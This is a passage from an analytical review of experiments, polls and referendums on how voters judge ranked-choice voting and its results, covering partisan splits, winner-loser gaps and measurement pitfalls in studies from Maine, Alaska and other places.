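Under ranked-choice voting, 51% of Republicans were dissatisfied with the results, compared with 42% of independents and 37% of Democrats, according to the researchers' brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group. Some people in every party would have been dissatisfied under plurality too, so these percentages don't measure how much dissatisfaction the rule caused. Cerrone and McClintock connect the partisan split to attitudes to change in general. In total, 65% of Republicans opposed changing American electoral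 rules, compared with 36% of independents and 12% of Democrats.

Recent defeats may also affect how voters judge results. Experiments on American presidential elections have found that people regard a winner as less legitimate if he lost the popular vote. This penalty appears consistently among Democrats, whose candidates lost that way in 2000 and 2016. In Maine in 2018, it was a Republican who led in first choices but lost under ranked-choice voting. People may become attached to a standard when ignoring it has cost their side an election. If so, the partisan split over ranked-choice voting could narrow or reverse after Republicans win a few elections that way.

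The timing may have enlarged the penalty. The survey period included the presidential election of 3 November 2020 and the days after it, when leads in several states changed hands as officials counted postal ballots. People may have been unusually suspicious of disappearing leads that week. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, since all of them were reading the same news.

### What the satisfaction score measures

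The seven indicators in Cerrone and McClintock's score are usability, comprehensibility, fairness, transparency, representativeness, legitimacy and support. Usability and comprehensibility concern the ballot and the count. Representativeness is closer to a judgement of the winner, while fairness and legitimacy could refer to the winner, the rule or both.

Combining the indicators into one score matters most when comparing rules. Suppose the seven indicators count equally, and ranked-choice voting scores one point lower than plurality on usability, comprehensibility and transparency but the same on the other four. Its overall score would be three-sevenths of a point lower, and a reader could easily take this to mean that people thought the result less fair, when they had found it just as fair but harder to follow.

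This problem affects the comparison within ranked-choice voting less. Voters use the same ballot whether or not the first-round leader wins, so usability should be about the same in both groups, and the drop in satisfaction after a come-from-behind win probably reflects something about the result. Comprehension could still account for part of the drop, because someone who doesn't understand how votes transfer can make sense of the count only when the leader wins.

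Analyzing the seven answers separately would help settle this. McClintock (2021) posted the cleaned data and the code behind the tables in *Voter Satisfaction Under Plurality, Runoff, and Ranked-Choice Voting*, so others can reanalyze them. If the penalty falls mainly on comprehensibility and transparency, better explanations of the count might reduce it, but a penalty on fairness and legitimacy would be harder to remove.

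### Ratings of the method

In most of the other experiments, participants judged the voting method rather than the winner. The largest is Anthony, Kimball and colleagues' (2021) *Support for Ranked Choice Voting and Partisanship of Voters*, which surveyed about 15,000 respondents online between April and August 2021. Everyone voted on the same potential 2024 presidential candidates by single vote and by ranking, first with four names and then with ten. They rated their satisfaction with each method from 0 to 10, then chose the one they preferred.

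| | White | Latino | Black | Asian American and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the single vote | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Satisfaction with the ranked vote | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Prefer the ranked vote | 19% | 26% | 23% | 31% |

Every group rated ranking above the midpoint of the scale but about one point below the single vote. When people had to pick one method, between two-thirds and four-fifths picked the single vote. A forced choice can produce a large majority even when the preference behind it is mild. Ranking may also have rated lower because participants had to put ten candidates in order, which is more work than most American ranked ballots require.

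This experiment randomized only the wording of the descriptions. Half of the respondents read one sentence about each method. The others also read how each count works, including that a single-vote winner may lack a majority and that a ranked vote passes to the next choice if the first is eliminated. The researchers expected the longer description to help ranked-choice voting, but it lowered satisfaction with that method by 0.15 to 0.37 points, depending on the group, and with the single vote by 0.17 to 0.29 points. The gap between the two methods changed by at most 0.2 points, and in different directions for different groups. The longer description did not affect which method people preferred.

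A second random treatment did change preferences. Just before choosing, some respondents read that studies show ranked voting helps elect more women and people of color. This raised the share preferring ranked voting by 10 points among Latino respondents, 11 among Asian American respondents and 15 among Black respondents. The 3-point increase among white respondents was not statistically significant. However, the team's brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group reports that white Democrats responded about as strongly as the other groups, while white Republicans did not. Telling respondents that ranked voting confuses some people had little effect, except for a 4-point fall among Black respondents.

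These two results are consistent if people care more about a rule's purpose than about how it works. The long description explained how votes transfer but not what problem this solves. The diversity message gave some respondents a reason to want the rule, even though it left out how transfers work. No respondent read the usual argument for ranked-choice voting, that it stops similar candidates from splitting the vote, so the experiment cannot show whether that argument would have persuaded them.

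Anthony and Kimball had found much the same in a smaller survey, of 1,000 American adults, just before the 2020 election. Respondents cast both a single vote and a ranked vote, in random order, on the actual presidential candidates Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Howie Hawkins, Jo Jorgensen and Kanye West. Anthony and Kimball report in a brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group that 78% of respondents preferred the single vote. But on a four-point scale of ease, the single vote averaged 3.54 and the ranked vote 3.37, and more than 70% of respondents gave both the same rating. Difficulty alone can hardly explain such a large majority for the single vote.

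The same respondents rated how important it is for a winner to have a majority. Forty-nine percent called it very or extremely important, and 21% said it mattered little or not at all. Older people valued majorities more than younger people did, yet only 6.5% of those aged 65 and over preferred ranked-choice voting, compared with just over 40% of those aged 18 to 25. Many people evidently like majority rule in principle without connecting it to the counting method. This would also explain why Cerrone and McClintock's participants were content with a plurality winner without a majority.

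### Status quo bias and familiarity

Researchers often attribute the preference for the single vote to status quo bias, a tendency to favour what is already in place. André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi argue this using the two surveys described earlier, in which people voted by single vote, approval, ranking and points. They rescaled each person's four ratings to add up to 10, so someone indifferent between the methods would give each one 2.5. The single vote averaged 3.36 in the survey with real candidates and 3.08 in the one with fictional candidates. The other three methods each averaged about 2.2 or 2.3.

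Blais and colleagues found that the single vote was much more popular with older people, who have used it longest. They did not find two patterns one would expect if people disliked complexity. They found no difference in scores between the three unfamiliar methods, although approving of several candidates is simpler than giving each of them points, and they did not find that less educated people were keener on the single vote. Their summary appears in *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting*, a collection edited by Drutman and Strano (2022).

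The evidence on education is less clear than this suggests. In Anthony and Kimball's survey, 31% of college graduates preferred ranked-choice voting, compared with 17% of people with no more than a high school degree. In the larger study, support rose with education in all four racial groups, with a gap of 6 to 12 percentage points between the least and most educated. Complexity may therefore affect support, although age is a stronger predictor in both studies.

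Lower satisfaction with ranked-choice results may instead come from unfamiliarity, which is a more hopeful explanation for reformers because voters can get used to a new rule. Cerrone and McClintock found that people unfamiliar with a rule were less satisfied with its results, especially when the rule was ranked-choice voting. Among those who said they were very familiar with the rule they had been shown, satisfaction was as high under ranked-choice voting as under the others. The researchers infer that voters learn to like it. But they did not assign familiarity at random, and the influence could run the other way, since people who like the idea of ranking are more likely to read about it.

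Melody Crowder-Meyer, Shana Kushner Gadarian and Jessica Trounstine came closer to testing voters' experience itself, in an experiment they describe in New America's *RCV is Neither Panacea nor Catastrophe for Minority Representation*. Americans voted in imaginary local elections for mayor and city council. The researchers randomly assigned them to use plurality or to rank all four candidates. Those who ranked the candidates had less trust in the vote count and in the officials in charge.

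Six weeks later the researchers invited some participants back, and 530 voted again. All of them ranked the candidates this time, though 185 had used plurality in the first round and 345 had ranked. After the second round the distrust had faded, and participants answered more questions about the method correctly. This is better evidence for the habit explanation than a survey of people who already know the rule. But the second round had no plurality group, so people who kept using plurality might also have become more trusting.

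Participants distrusted the officials in the first round even though they had no surprising winner to resent. The researchers looked at how each person ranked the names but did not count the votes to determine a winner. Unfamiliarity with ranking was apparently enough to cause the distrust. In a real first election under the rule, a come-from-behind win would add to doubts that some voters already have.

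### How losers feel

Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine how people feel about the result after voting. Barkley's (2025) *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting*, a master's project at Duke University, randomly gave participants one of six mock ballots. One was single-choice, and the other five were ranked ballots with different layouts and instructions. Participants who used ranked ballots were less satisfied with the voting method than the single-choice group, but more satisfied with the outcome and more likely to think it fair, whatever their own preferences. They also felt that their ballots captured their preferences better.

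Barkley's (2025) conference presentation of the study describes the effect on satisfaction with the method as slight and nearly null. It reports a sample of 923 eligible American voters, recruited online with a gift card lottery, and ballots listing five candidates from the 2024 elections. If the six groups were equal in size, only about 154 people used the single-choice ballot. Every comparison between the two methods depends on that group, so the favourable result on outcomes needs repeating with more people.

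Barkley also found that the only ranked ballot that significantly reduced people's confidence in the count was a grid with poor instructions. Almost 80% of all participants found their ballot somewhat or extremely easy. More conservative participants were less likely to think a ranked-choice outcome fair. This matches the partisan split that Cerrone and McClintock found, but the pattern disappeared among those who used the optical-scan version of the ballot.

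One theory is that ranked-choice voting makes losing easier to accept, because voters who have to choose a second favourite think about that candidate's merits and may then mind less if that candidate wins. Huet-Vaughn and Hou (2026) tested this in *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric* with 750 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each participant voted for governor in a five-person electorate, choosing among three unnamed candidates based on short statements by real politicians.

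The researchers picked the other four votes from ballots they had collected earlier, so that every participant's favourite lost. In the ranked-choice group, the winner was always the participant's second choice. Participants then rated their feelings about the winner on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The ranked-choice group scored 0.026 points lower than the plurality group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.225 lower to 0.173 higher. If ranking makes people feel better about a loss in this setting, it does so by less than a fifth of a point. The design seems to favour ranked-choice voting, because the ranked-choice participants got their second favourite, while the plurality participants never named a second choice and some may have ended up with their least favourite candidate. The plurality participants still felt no worse about the winner.

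Fischer, Lee and Lelkes (2021), in *Electoral Systems and Political Attitudes*, studied the winner-loser gap with money at stake. They assigned each participant to one of three, four or five teams, each with a position on a number line, and matched them with up to 22 other people playing at the same time. Voting cost one token, worth 25 cents. Under plurality and ranked-choice voting, participants received 11 tokens minus the distance between their team and the winning one. A third group played under proportional representation, where the payout depended on every team's share of the vote.

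After learning the result, participants said how satisfied they were with it and how fair they thought the election had been. The researchers compared the answers of participants whose payout was well above average with those of participants whose payout was well below it. The gap in satisfaction between the two groups was about the same under ranked-choice voting as under plurality, and smaller under proportional representation. The gap in perceived fairness was smaller under ranked-choice voting than under plurality.

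On this evidence, ranked-choice voting does not narrow the gap between winners and losers in satisfaction with the result, but it does narrow the gap in how fair they think the election was. The voting rule did not change average perceived legitimacy, so losers must think somewhat better of the election and winners somewhat worse, though reformers usually mention only the losers.

Ranked-choice voting and proportional representation narrowed the gap only when there were five teams, and few American general elections have five serious contenders. Participants also divided tokens between themselves and another player whose vote they knew, and they gave more to players who had voted the same way. This favouritism was stronger under ranked-choice voting than under plurality, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

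In *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes*, Gutiérrez, Simmons and Transue (2022) set out to show that ranked-choice voting increases support for democracy and for the winner, even among people who preferred another candidate. Participants voted in a hypothetical ranked-choice election, a hypothetical plurality election or neither. The researchers found some evidence that taking part in a ranked-choice election affects how people see democracy.

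That result is weak evidence for ranked-choice voting over plurality. Huet-Vaughn and Hou point out that Gutiérrez and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between the two voting groups on the question about supporting a winner one did not vote for. A difference between ranked-choice participants and people who held no election might come from the act of voting, which plurality also involves. Roughly half the participants also answered after their favourite had won, so there were fewer losers among whom an effect could be detected.

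Seeing their second choice win may change what voters do without changing how they feel about the winner. In Liu's charity contests, which used real donations, students came back to vote more often after their second choice had won a ranked count. Huet-Vaughn and Hou's participants also saw their second choice win, but felt no warmer towards the winner. People can decide that voting was worthwhile without liking the result, and Liu's students had several weeks to reach that view, while Huet-Vaughn and Hou's online participants spent about two minutes taking part.

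### Getting one's way and fair procedure

Other experiments measure how much the procedure matters compared with getting the result one wants. The largest set comes from Sweden, where Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments, then another to check the results. They varied both how a decision was made and whether it went the participant's way, and asked how willing people were to accept and comply with it.

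In one group of experiments, participants read about a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in local schools. They then learned that experts, elected politicians or a referendum had approved or rejected it. In another group, researchers gave school classes real money, worth about $290 on average, which each class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or kept for a party. Some classes decided by direct vote and others through representatives or experts.

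Getting the decision they preferred raised people's acceptance about twice as much as the best procedure did. The procedures compared were very different, since a referendum gives people a say that an expert ruling does not. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made any difference. In the final experiment, on a local ban on begging, 1,001 Swedish adults were not significantly more willing to accept a decision by referendum than one by the local council, but they were much more willing to accept a decision they agreed with.

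The outcome also influenced how fair people thought the procedure was. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way gave the same procedure higher fairness ratings than people who did not. Fairness ratings in surveys after a real election are therefore hard to interpret, because they partly reflect whether the respondent's side won. This is a good reason to use experiments that randomise the result as well as the rule.

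*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two later survey experiments on the general population, in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support*, whose design largely follows that of Esaiasson and colleagues, tests whether outcomes also matter most when researchers measure support for the political system instead of acceptance of one decision. The distinction matters for elections because a fair rule might do little to help people accept a particular loss but still keep them loyal to the system over many years.

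None of these experiments compares ways of counting votes, so the factor of two does not directly apply to a change of counting rule. But they suggest that replacing Golden with Bruce Poliquin would probably have changed individual Mainers' satisfaction far more than electing either man by a different count. Replacing Golden would have pleased one side and disappointed the other, so average satisfaction might barely have changed. A change of rule could affect each person less and still matter overall if it changed most people's satisfaction in the same direction.

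### Why the experiments disagree

The studies of ranked-choice voting look contradictory mainly because they measure different things on people in different situations.

| Experiment | What participants did | What they judged | Ranked-choice voting compared with plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrone and McClintock | Judged results modelled on Maine | Seven indicators combined | Lower, especially after a come-from-behind win |
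| Anthony and colleagues | Voted by both methods | The method | About one point lower out of 10 |
| New America (Crowder-Meyer and colleagues) | Voted, with no winner declared | Trust in the count and officials | Lower at first, then no lasting difference |
| Barkley | Filled in one mock ballot | The method and the outcome | Slightly lower for the method, higher for the outcome |
| Fischer and colleagues | Voted for money | The outcome and its fairness | Same gap in satisfaction, smaller gap in fairness |
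| Huet-Vaughn and Hou | Voted and saw their favourite lose | The winner | No difference |

Much of the variation between studies comes from what people are asked to rate. Ranked-choice voting scores slightly to moderately lower than plurality in every study where people rate the method, but it does as well or better when they rate the outcome or the winner after voting. Cerrone and McClintock's result is the exception, and their score mixes the two kinds of rating.

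Voting in an election may also affect how people judge its result. Cerrone and McClintock's participants judged a contest in which they had not voted, and the most prominent fact about a come-from-behind win is that the candidate with the most first choices lost. People who have just filled in a ranked ballot can also consider what happened to their own second choice. This would explain why Barkley's participants were more positive, but nobody has tested it by randomly assigning some people to vote and others only to read about the same come-from-behind result.

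Most participants also had nothing to gain or lose from the result, though Fischer and colleagues' players had a couple of dollars at risk and Liu's students were directing real donations. People care much more about who wins a congressional election, and the Swedish experiments suggest that their reactions would then depend even more on who won. That might make the effect of the rule hard to detect, or the losing side might blame the rule for its defeat.

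Novelty puts ranked-choice voting at a disadvantage in almost every study. Drutman and Strano note that people who first encounter it in an experiment tend to prefer plurality, while polls in places that already use it tend to show support for it. They advise scepticism about experiments that measure preferences between the two rules. A single session captures a first reaction, which is good evidence for a state about to hold its first ranked election but poor evidence for one that has held several. Still, places that keep ranked-choice voting may have been friendlier to it from the start, so familiarity may not fully explain the favourable polls.

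Experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a real result. New America's *The Voting Experience* notes that laboratory conditions may miss the influence of the media and of other people. In 2018, Mainers heard their governor call the election stolen and saw the losing candidate take his case to court. No participant in these studies had a party leader telling them what to think of the count. Such messages could have increased the penalty for a come-from-behind win or, among the winner's supporters, removed it.

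The experiments also leave out campaigns, which may make ranked-choice voting look worse than it is. Besides their experiment, Huet-Vaughn and Hou compared candidates' official statements in 19 places that adopted the rule with those in neighbouring cities that did not. The share of statements with a negative tone fell by 6.4 percentage points after adoption, from 7.8%. If voters like a more positive campaign, the rule could indirectly improve their view of the winner, but an experiment that gives both groups identical candidates would not measure this effect.

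The largest gap in this research is that no experiment has yet measured how many people would refuse to accept a come-from-behind winner. The Swedish experiments asked people whether they would comply with a decision they disliked. For ranked-choice voting, Gutiérrez and colleagues came nearest to this by asking whether people would support a winner they had not voted for. Cerrone and McClintock included legitimacy in their score, but only as one of its seven parts.

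## Surveys and referendums in places that use ranked-choice voting

*Exit Polling Shows Alaskans Found Ranked Choice Voting Simple* (Lucky, 2024) reports that 84% of 600 Alaskans polled around the November 2024 election called ranked-choice voting simple. In the same election, a measure to repeal it received 49.88% of the vote. These results are compatible, because voters can find a ballot easy to use and still want to abolish it. Neither figure shows whether Alaskans were happy with the people they elected.

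Polls and referendums reach people who, unlike most participants in the experiments, have used ranked-choice voting in real elections. But these voters were not randomly assigned a voting system, so their answers also reflect where they live, which party they support and who won.

### What the pollsters asked

One of the best documented polls followed Alaska's first ranked-choice general election, in November 2022. Patinkin Research Strategies conducted it for Alaskans for Better Elections, which campaigns for the system, and interviewed 800 people who said they had voted. The group's *Polling Shows Alaskan Voters Received Clear Instructions on the System* (2022) includes the pollster's memo. Asked how "simple or difficult" it was to fill out the ballot, 59% said very simple, 20% somewhat simple and 20% difficult.

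Most of the other well-known figures come from FairVote, which commissioned or helped to run many of the polls. Its one-page list, *Voters Love Ranked Choice Voting* (2025), gives headline percentages without samples or question wording. The table adds the pollster, sponsor and sample where published.

| Poll | Pollster and sponsor | People polled | Ease or understanding | Support for the method |
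|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, November 2018 | Student interviewers for the Bangor Daily News, funded by FairVote | 1,015 voters | 74% easy | 61% keep or expand |
| Maine's 2nd District, autumn 2022 | SurveyUSA, for FairVote | District voters among 1,475 Maine adults | 82% easy | |
| Alaska, November 2022 | Patinkin, for Alaskans for Better Elections | 800 voters | 79% simple | |
| Maine, October 2024 | SurveyUSA, with FairVote | 1,079 likely voters | 82% easy | 57% support ranking |
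| Alaska, November 2024 | Alaskans for Better Elections and FairVote | 600 voters | 84% simple | |
| Portland, Oregon, 2024 | FM3, for the city | 1,658 voters | 91% understood the ballot | |
| New York City, June 2025 | SurveyUSA, for FairVote | Primary voters | 96% simple | 76% keep or expand |
| Maine primaries, 2026 | SurveyUSA, with FairVote | 1,048 likely voters | 84% easy, among those who rank | 70%, among those who rank |
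| Washington, DC, June 2026 | SurveyUSA, released by FairVote | 542 likely and actual voters | 78% simple | 74% support ranking |

None of these headline results concerns the winner. Four entries on FairVote's list use the word "satisfied", but they refer to the method or the experience of voting. In Santa Fe in 2018 and in Utah's cities in 2023, 94% of respondents were satisfied with ranked-choice voting. In Boulder in 2023, 77% were satisfied with their voting experience, as were 86% in Utah in 2021. Satisfaction with the experience could have reasons unrelated to the winner, such as a short queue.

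Utah's rise from 86% to 94% may also be partly because the cities where people liked ranked-choice voting least had stopped using it before the second poll. City councils there choose whether to use the method. FairVote's earlier figures covered 20 cities, while Hutchinson counts about a dozen in *New surveys*.

The finding that most people can manage a ranked ballot is well supported, because pollsters with no stake in the reform get similar answers. In *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System*, Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) used money from two universities to survey 700 Alaskans just before the November 2022 election. Fifty-nine percent said it was very easy to know how to take part in the state's elections, and another 25% said it was somewhat easy. In a Portland poll that the city itself paid for, 91% said they understood how to fill in the ballot.

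However, a single figure for everyone who understood their ballot can hide weaker understanding. The Portland City Auditor's *Exit Poll* (2024) reports that 86% of voters of colour understood their ballot, but only 48% understood it "very well". In District 1, in the east of the city, the figures were 89% and 55%.

Support for the method varies more, partly because pollsters ask different questions of different people. In the 2024 Maine poll, 57% favoured ranking candidates and 35% opposed it, according to FairVote's *New Ranked Choice Poll in Maine* (2024). The 70% from 2026 leaves out everyone who did not rank. FairVote's *New Maine primary poll shows Bobby Charles, Hannah Pingree, and Joe Baldacci* (2026) gives the comparable 2024 figure as 64%, so about half of the apparent 13-point rise comes from the change in who was counted. The 2026 poll also sampled only primary voters.

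Survey responses also depend on whether people have voted yet. SurveyUSA took its 2024 Maine poll before election day, so respondents could not have been reacting to that year's results. In Washington, where only some respondents had voted, FairVote's *Poll* (2026) reports that 87% of those who had already voted found the ballot simple, compared with 78% of the whole sample. Some of the doubts therefore came from people who had not yet filled in the ballot.

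Polls in other cities have found majority support for ranked-choice voting. San Francisco has used the method since 2004, and Oakland, Berkeley and San Leandro have used it since 2010. In a 2024 Bay Area poll, 92% of respondents said they understood the method well, and 70% wanted to keep or expand it. A separate poll of Portland voters, taken after the city's first ranked election, found that they preferred it to their old method by 63% to 28%.

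New York offers a rough check on whether such support depends on who wins. In an Edison Research poll after the 2021 primaries, when the moderate Eric Adams won the Democratic nomination for mayor, 95% of respondents called the ballot simple and 77% wanted to use ranked-choice voting in future local elections. In 2025, when the left-wing Zohran Mamdani won, the figures were 96% and 76%. The second question in 2025 offered keeping or expanding the method, so the 77% and 76% aren't exactly comparable, but support did not collapse when a different wing of the party won.

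### Comparing similar cities

The finding that 82% found a ranked ballot easy is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for an ordinary one. *Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting*, by Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey, provides that comparison. After the November 2014 elections, the Eagleton Poll at Rutgers University interviewed 1,220 voters in four Californian cities with ranked-choice voting and 969 in similar cities with plurality elections. Interviewers asked how easy it was "to understand the voting instructions".

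In the ranked-choice cities, 61% of respondents answered "very easy", compared with 73% in the plurality cities. When "somewhat easy" answers are included, the figures are 88% and 93%. After adjusting for age, race, education, gender and interest in the election, the researchers estimated the chance of answering "very easy" at 63% in the ranked-choice cities and 76% in the plurality cities. Ranking is therefore a little harder to follow than marking one name, though few people find either difficult.

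Donovan and colleagues found no difference between racial groups in how easy voters found the instructions in ranked-choice cities, although critics have worried that ranked ballots put minority voters at a disadvantage. The estimated chance of answering "very easy" was 60% or 61% for every group in those cities. In plurality cities, it was 79% for white voters, 69% for Latino voters, 67% for Black voters and 60% for Asian voters. The groups were level under ranked-choice voting mainly because white voters found the instructions harder there, so the result doesn't show that ranking helped anyone. Age made a bigger difference. For a 75-year-old, the estimate was 81% in plurality cities and 57% in ranked-choice cities.

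The 2014 survey followed one from November 2013, in which the same polling centre interviewed about 2,400 likely voters. Half lived in Minneapolis, St Paul and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and half in seven cities with plurality voting, including Boston, Seattle and Tulsa. Andrew Douglas and Sarah John analysed the two surveys in separate reports, which FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting in Practice* brings together. The percentages below leave out people who answered "don't know".

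| | Ranked-choice cities | Plurality cities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates criticised each other a great deal, 2013 | 5% | 25% |
| Candidates criticised each other a great deal, 2014 | 28% | 36% |
| Ranked-choice voting should be used in local elections, 2013 | 62% | 49% |
| Ranked-choice voting should be used in local elections, 2014 | 57% | 54% |

Tolbert (2014), in *Experiments in Election Reform*, found that in 2013, other things being equal, people in the ranked-choice cities had a 29% chance of being very satisfied with how candidates had run their campaigns, compared with 22% in the plurality cities. They were no more satisfied with the choice of candidates. Tolbert also estimated support for ranked-choice voting at 56% and 42%, lower than FairVote's figures from the same interviews, partly because she counted people with no opinion as not supporting it.

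One question in that survey came close to asking about the result: whether "the outcome of the election was decided in a fair way". Tolbert writes only that people in ranked-choice cities were no more likely to agree, but her table of estimates shows that they were significantly less likely to, with the odds of a "yes" about 24% lower. If 70% of people in a plurality city thought the outcome was fair, about 64% of similar people in a ranked-choice city would think so. FairVote's summary of the survey omits this question.

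The difference may have more to do with one contest, the Minneapolis mayoral race, than with the voting rule. The researchers interviewed extra people in Minneapolis, where 35 candidates ran for mayor that year in the city's first competitive citywide election under ranked-choice voting. Cambridge elects its council by the multi-seat form of the method, which counts votes differently.

### What matching can and cannot remove

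Researchers match cities to remove differences they can measure, such as size, region, racial make-up and party support. A survey comparing Minneapolis with a conservative suburb would mostly measure political differences. Comparing it with Seattle avoids that, since Barack Obama won 80% of the vote in one city and 85% in the other in 2008, and white people made up 68% and 69% of adults. The match is still imperfect, since Black residents made up 15% of adults in Minneapolis and 8% in Seattle, according to a table reproduced in Kropf's *Using Campaign Communications to Analyze Civility in Ranked Choice Voting Elections*.

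Researchers can adjust for such differences when they have data on them, but not for whatever led Minneapolis to adopt ranked-choice voting when Seattle had not. If people in Minneapolis already wanted more cooperative politics, they might have had milder campaigns under any rule, and they would have been more likely to support ranked-choice voting. Tolbert concludes from the 2013 results that "to know RCV is to like it", but the results are also consistent with the opposite explanation, that cities adopted it because they already liked the idea. The 2014 gap in support was only three points, which is weak evidence for either explanation.

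Matching doesn't equalise the candidates either. In the ranked-choice cities, the share reporting a great deal of criticism was 5% in 2013 and 28% in 2014. That 23-point difference under the same rule is larger than the difference between rules in either year. FairVote suggests that campaigns in the Bay Area had become milder before 2014. Oakland's mayoral race may simply have been rougher than the one in Minneapolis.

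The number of interviews also makes these studies look more precise than they are. About 2,400 people answered in 2013, but they lived in only ten cities, and everyone in a city had seen the same campaign. One unusually bitter race could move the average for a whole group of cities.

To check their comparison, Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents how well they understood California's top-two primary and winner-take-all voting, which applied to both groups of cities. The answers were about the same in both groups, so people in ranked-choice cities were not less confident about elections in general. This makes it more likely that the ranked ballot caused the gap in understanding. A comparable check for satisfaction would ask people in both groups about a plurality race held on the same day, such as the one for governor.

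*Ranked Choice Voting and Youth Voter Turnout*, a later study of the same set of elections, compares individual voting records from seven ranked-choice and fourteen plurality elections in 2013 and 2014. Overall turnout did not differ, but younger people were more likely to vote under ranked-choice voting. Records of who voted avoid the problems of self-reported opinion, but the cities chose their own voting rules, so other differences between them could explain the result.

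### How the winner-loser gap distorts a satisfaction score

Comparing satisfaction in two otherwise identical cities can mislead if different shares of their voters backed the winner. Tolbert estimates that backing one winning candidate, for either mayor or council, rather than none more than doubled the odds that a voter called the outcome fair. If 70% of voters who backed no winner thought the outcome fair, about 84% of those who backed one would. That gap of about 14 points is more than twice the difference between the voting rules, and in the opposite direction.

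Suppose that one city uses plurality and another uses ranked-choice voting, and that ranked-choice voting raises the share of satisfied voters by three percentage points, both among those who backed the winner and among those who didn't. The only other difference is that fewer people in the ranked-choice city backed the winner.

| | Plurality city | Ranked-choice city |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents whose candidate won | 60% | 45% |
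| Satisfied, among those whose candidate won | 80% | 83% |
| Satisfied, among those whose candidate lost | 40% | 43% |
| Satisfied, among all respondents | 64% | 61% |

The plurality score is 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 40 = 64. The ranked-choice score is 0.45 × 83 + 0.55 × 43 = 61. Ranked-choice voting scores three points lower overall, even though it scores three points higher among both winners and losers. Because winners score 40 points higher than losers, every ten-percentage-point change in the share of winners moves the total by four points, which is more than the three-point benefit of ranked-choice voting in this example.

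Reporting winners and losers separately, or weighting both cities to the same share of winners, fixes this problem. If each group makes up half the respondents, the scores become 60% and 63%, which shows the true difference. None of the published poll summaries in the first table does either. A high satisfaction figure in a city election with a landslide winner may therefore reflect only that most respondents voted for the winner.

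Under ranked-choice voting, it is less clear which voters count as winners. In Maine's June 2026 Democratic primary for governor, Hannah Pingree was the first choice of 23% of voters, but 51% of all ballots counted for her at the end. If 80% of winners and 40% of losers are satisfied, total satisfaction would be 49% if only her first-choice voters felt like winners and 60% if everyone whose ballot ended up counting for her did. In the experiment by Huet-Vaughn and Hou, people whose second choice won felt no warmer towards the winner than plurality voters who had lost. But nobody seems to have asked the 28% whose ballots transferred to Pingree how they felt.

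### Party differences in Maine and Alaska

Maine and Alaska, the two states with the most experience of statewide ranked elections, both show large gaps between the parties. The Maine figures below come from the 2018 exit poll, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Exit polling finds narrow majority of Mainers back expansion of ranked-choice voting* (2018) and FairVote's *Maine Voters Want to Keep RCV* (2018). The Alaska figures come from Sinclair and colleagues, who asked whether more states should adopt election laws like Alaska's.

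| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Maine 2018: ranking was easy | 87% | 56% |
| Maine 2018: expand its use | 81% | 6% |
| Maine 2018: stop using it | 14% | 72% |
| Alaska 2022: easy to know how to take part | 88% | 82% |
| Alaska 2022: more states should adopt it | 70% | 9% |
| Alaska 2022: more states should not adopt it | 5% | 66% |

In Alaska, the parties differed by six points on whether ranked-choice voting was easy and by 61 points on whether other states should adopt it. Republicans mostly knew how to use the system but disliked it. In Maine, twice as many Republicans found ranking easy as wanted to keep or expand it.

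With gaps this wide, the party make-up of a sample can determine the overall result. Independents in Alaska favoured spreading the system by 42% to 30%. In a sample of 50% Democrats, 20% independents and 30% Republicans, each group's rate of support would produce 46% support overall. Swapping the Democratic and Republican shares would reduce that to 34%, with no change in support within any group.

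The party gap may reflect a difference between winners and losers, and the timing in Alaska fits that explanation. Sinclair and colleagues interviewed people two months after the Democrat Mary Peltola beat two Republicans in the special election for the US House. Sixty-one percent of Republicans thought the new rules benefited Democrats, compared with 13% of Democrats. The researchers conclude that the first result under a new rule hardens opinion along party lines. That is plausible, but they had no comparable earlier survey to show how far opinion had moved.

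Students interviewed Maine voters on 6 November 2018, and 72% of Republicans wanted to stop using ranked-choice voting. They could not have been reacting to the Republican Bruce Poliquin's loss to Jared Golden, because the ranked count that decided it came nine days later. The Bangor Daily News traces the partisan divide to the campaign for adoption, which gained force after the Republican Paul LePage had twice won the governorship without a majority. That history gave Republicans reason to see the reform as aimed at them.

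Support also varies with beliefs about politics. Sinclair and colleagues found that Alaskans who distrusted experts or held strongly nationalist views were more likely to prefer closed party primaries to the state's system, even after controlling for party. Hostility to political elites made no difference. A few Republican victories might therefore reduce Republican opposition without eliminating it.

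### Repeal votes in Burlington and Alaska

A referendum avoids several of these problems, because it counts everyone who turns out and the result has consequences. But it tests acceptance only indirectly. A repeal vote measures whether a majority is willing to keep the voting rule, and losers can let the winner govern while still organising a lawful vote to change it. In Burlington, Bob Kiss served out his term as mayor after the disputed count of 2009, even though the city voted to abandon ranked-choice voting a year later.

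| Vote | Share for adopting or keeping ranked-choice voting | What else was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington, March 2010 | 48% | A return to runoffs for mayor |
| Maine, November 2016 | 52.1% | |
| Maine, June 2018 | 53.8% | |
| Alaska, November 2020 | 50.6% | Top-four primary, donor disclosure |
| Burlington, March 2021 | 64% | City council elections only |
| Alaska, November 2024 | 50.12% | Top-four primary |
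| Alaska, November 2026 | 54% | Top-four primary, donor disclosure |

Burlington is the standard example of voters repealing ranked-choice voting because they disliked the winner. The repeal passed by 3,972 votes to 3,669, so it would have failed if 152 people had switched sides. Kiss, who had won the election, was by then in serious trouble over the finances of the city's telecommunications company, and some people probably voted against him as much as against ranked-choice voting. Andy Montroll's supporters also had a real complaint about the method, which had eliminated him even though he was the Condorcet winner.

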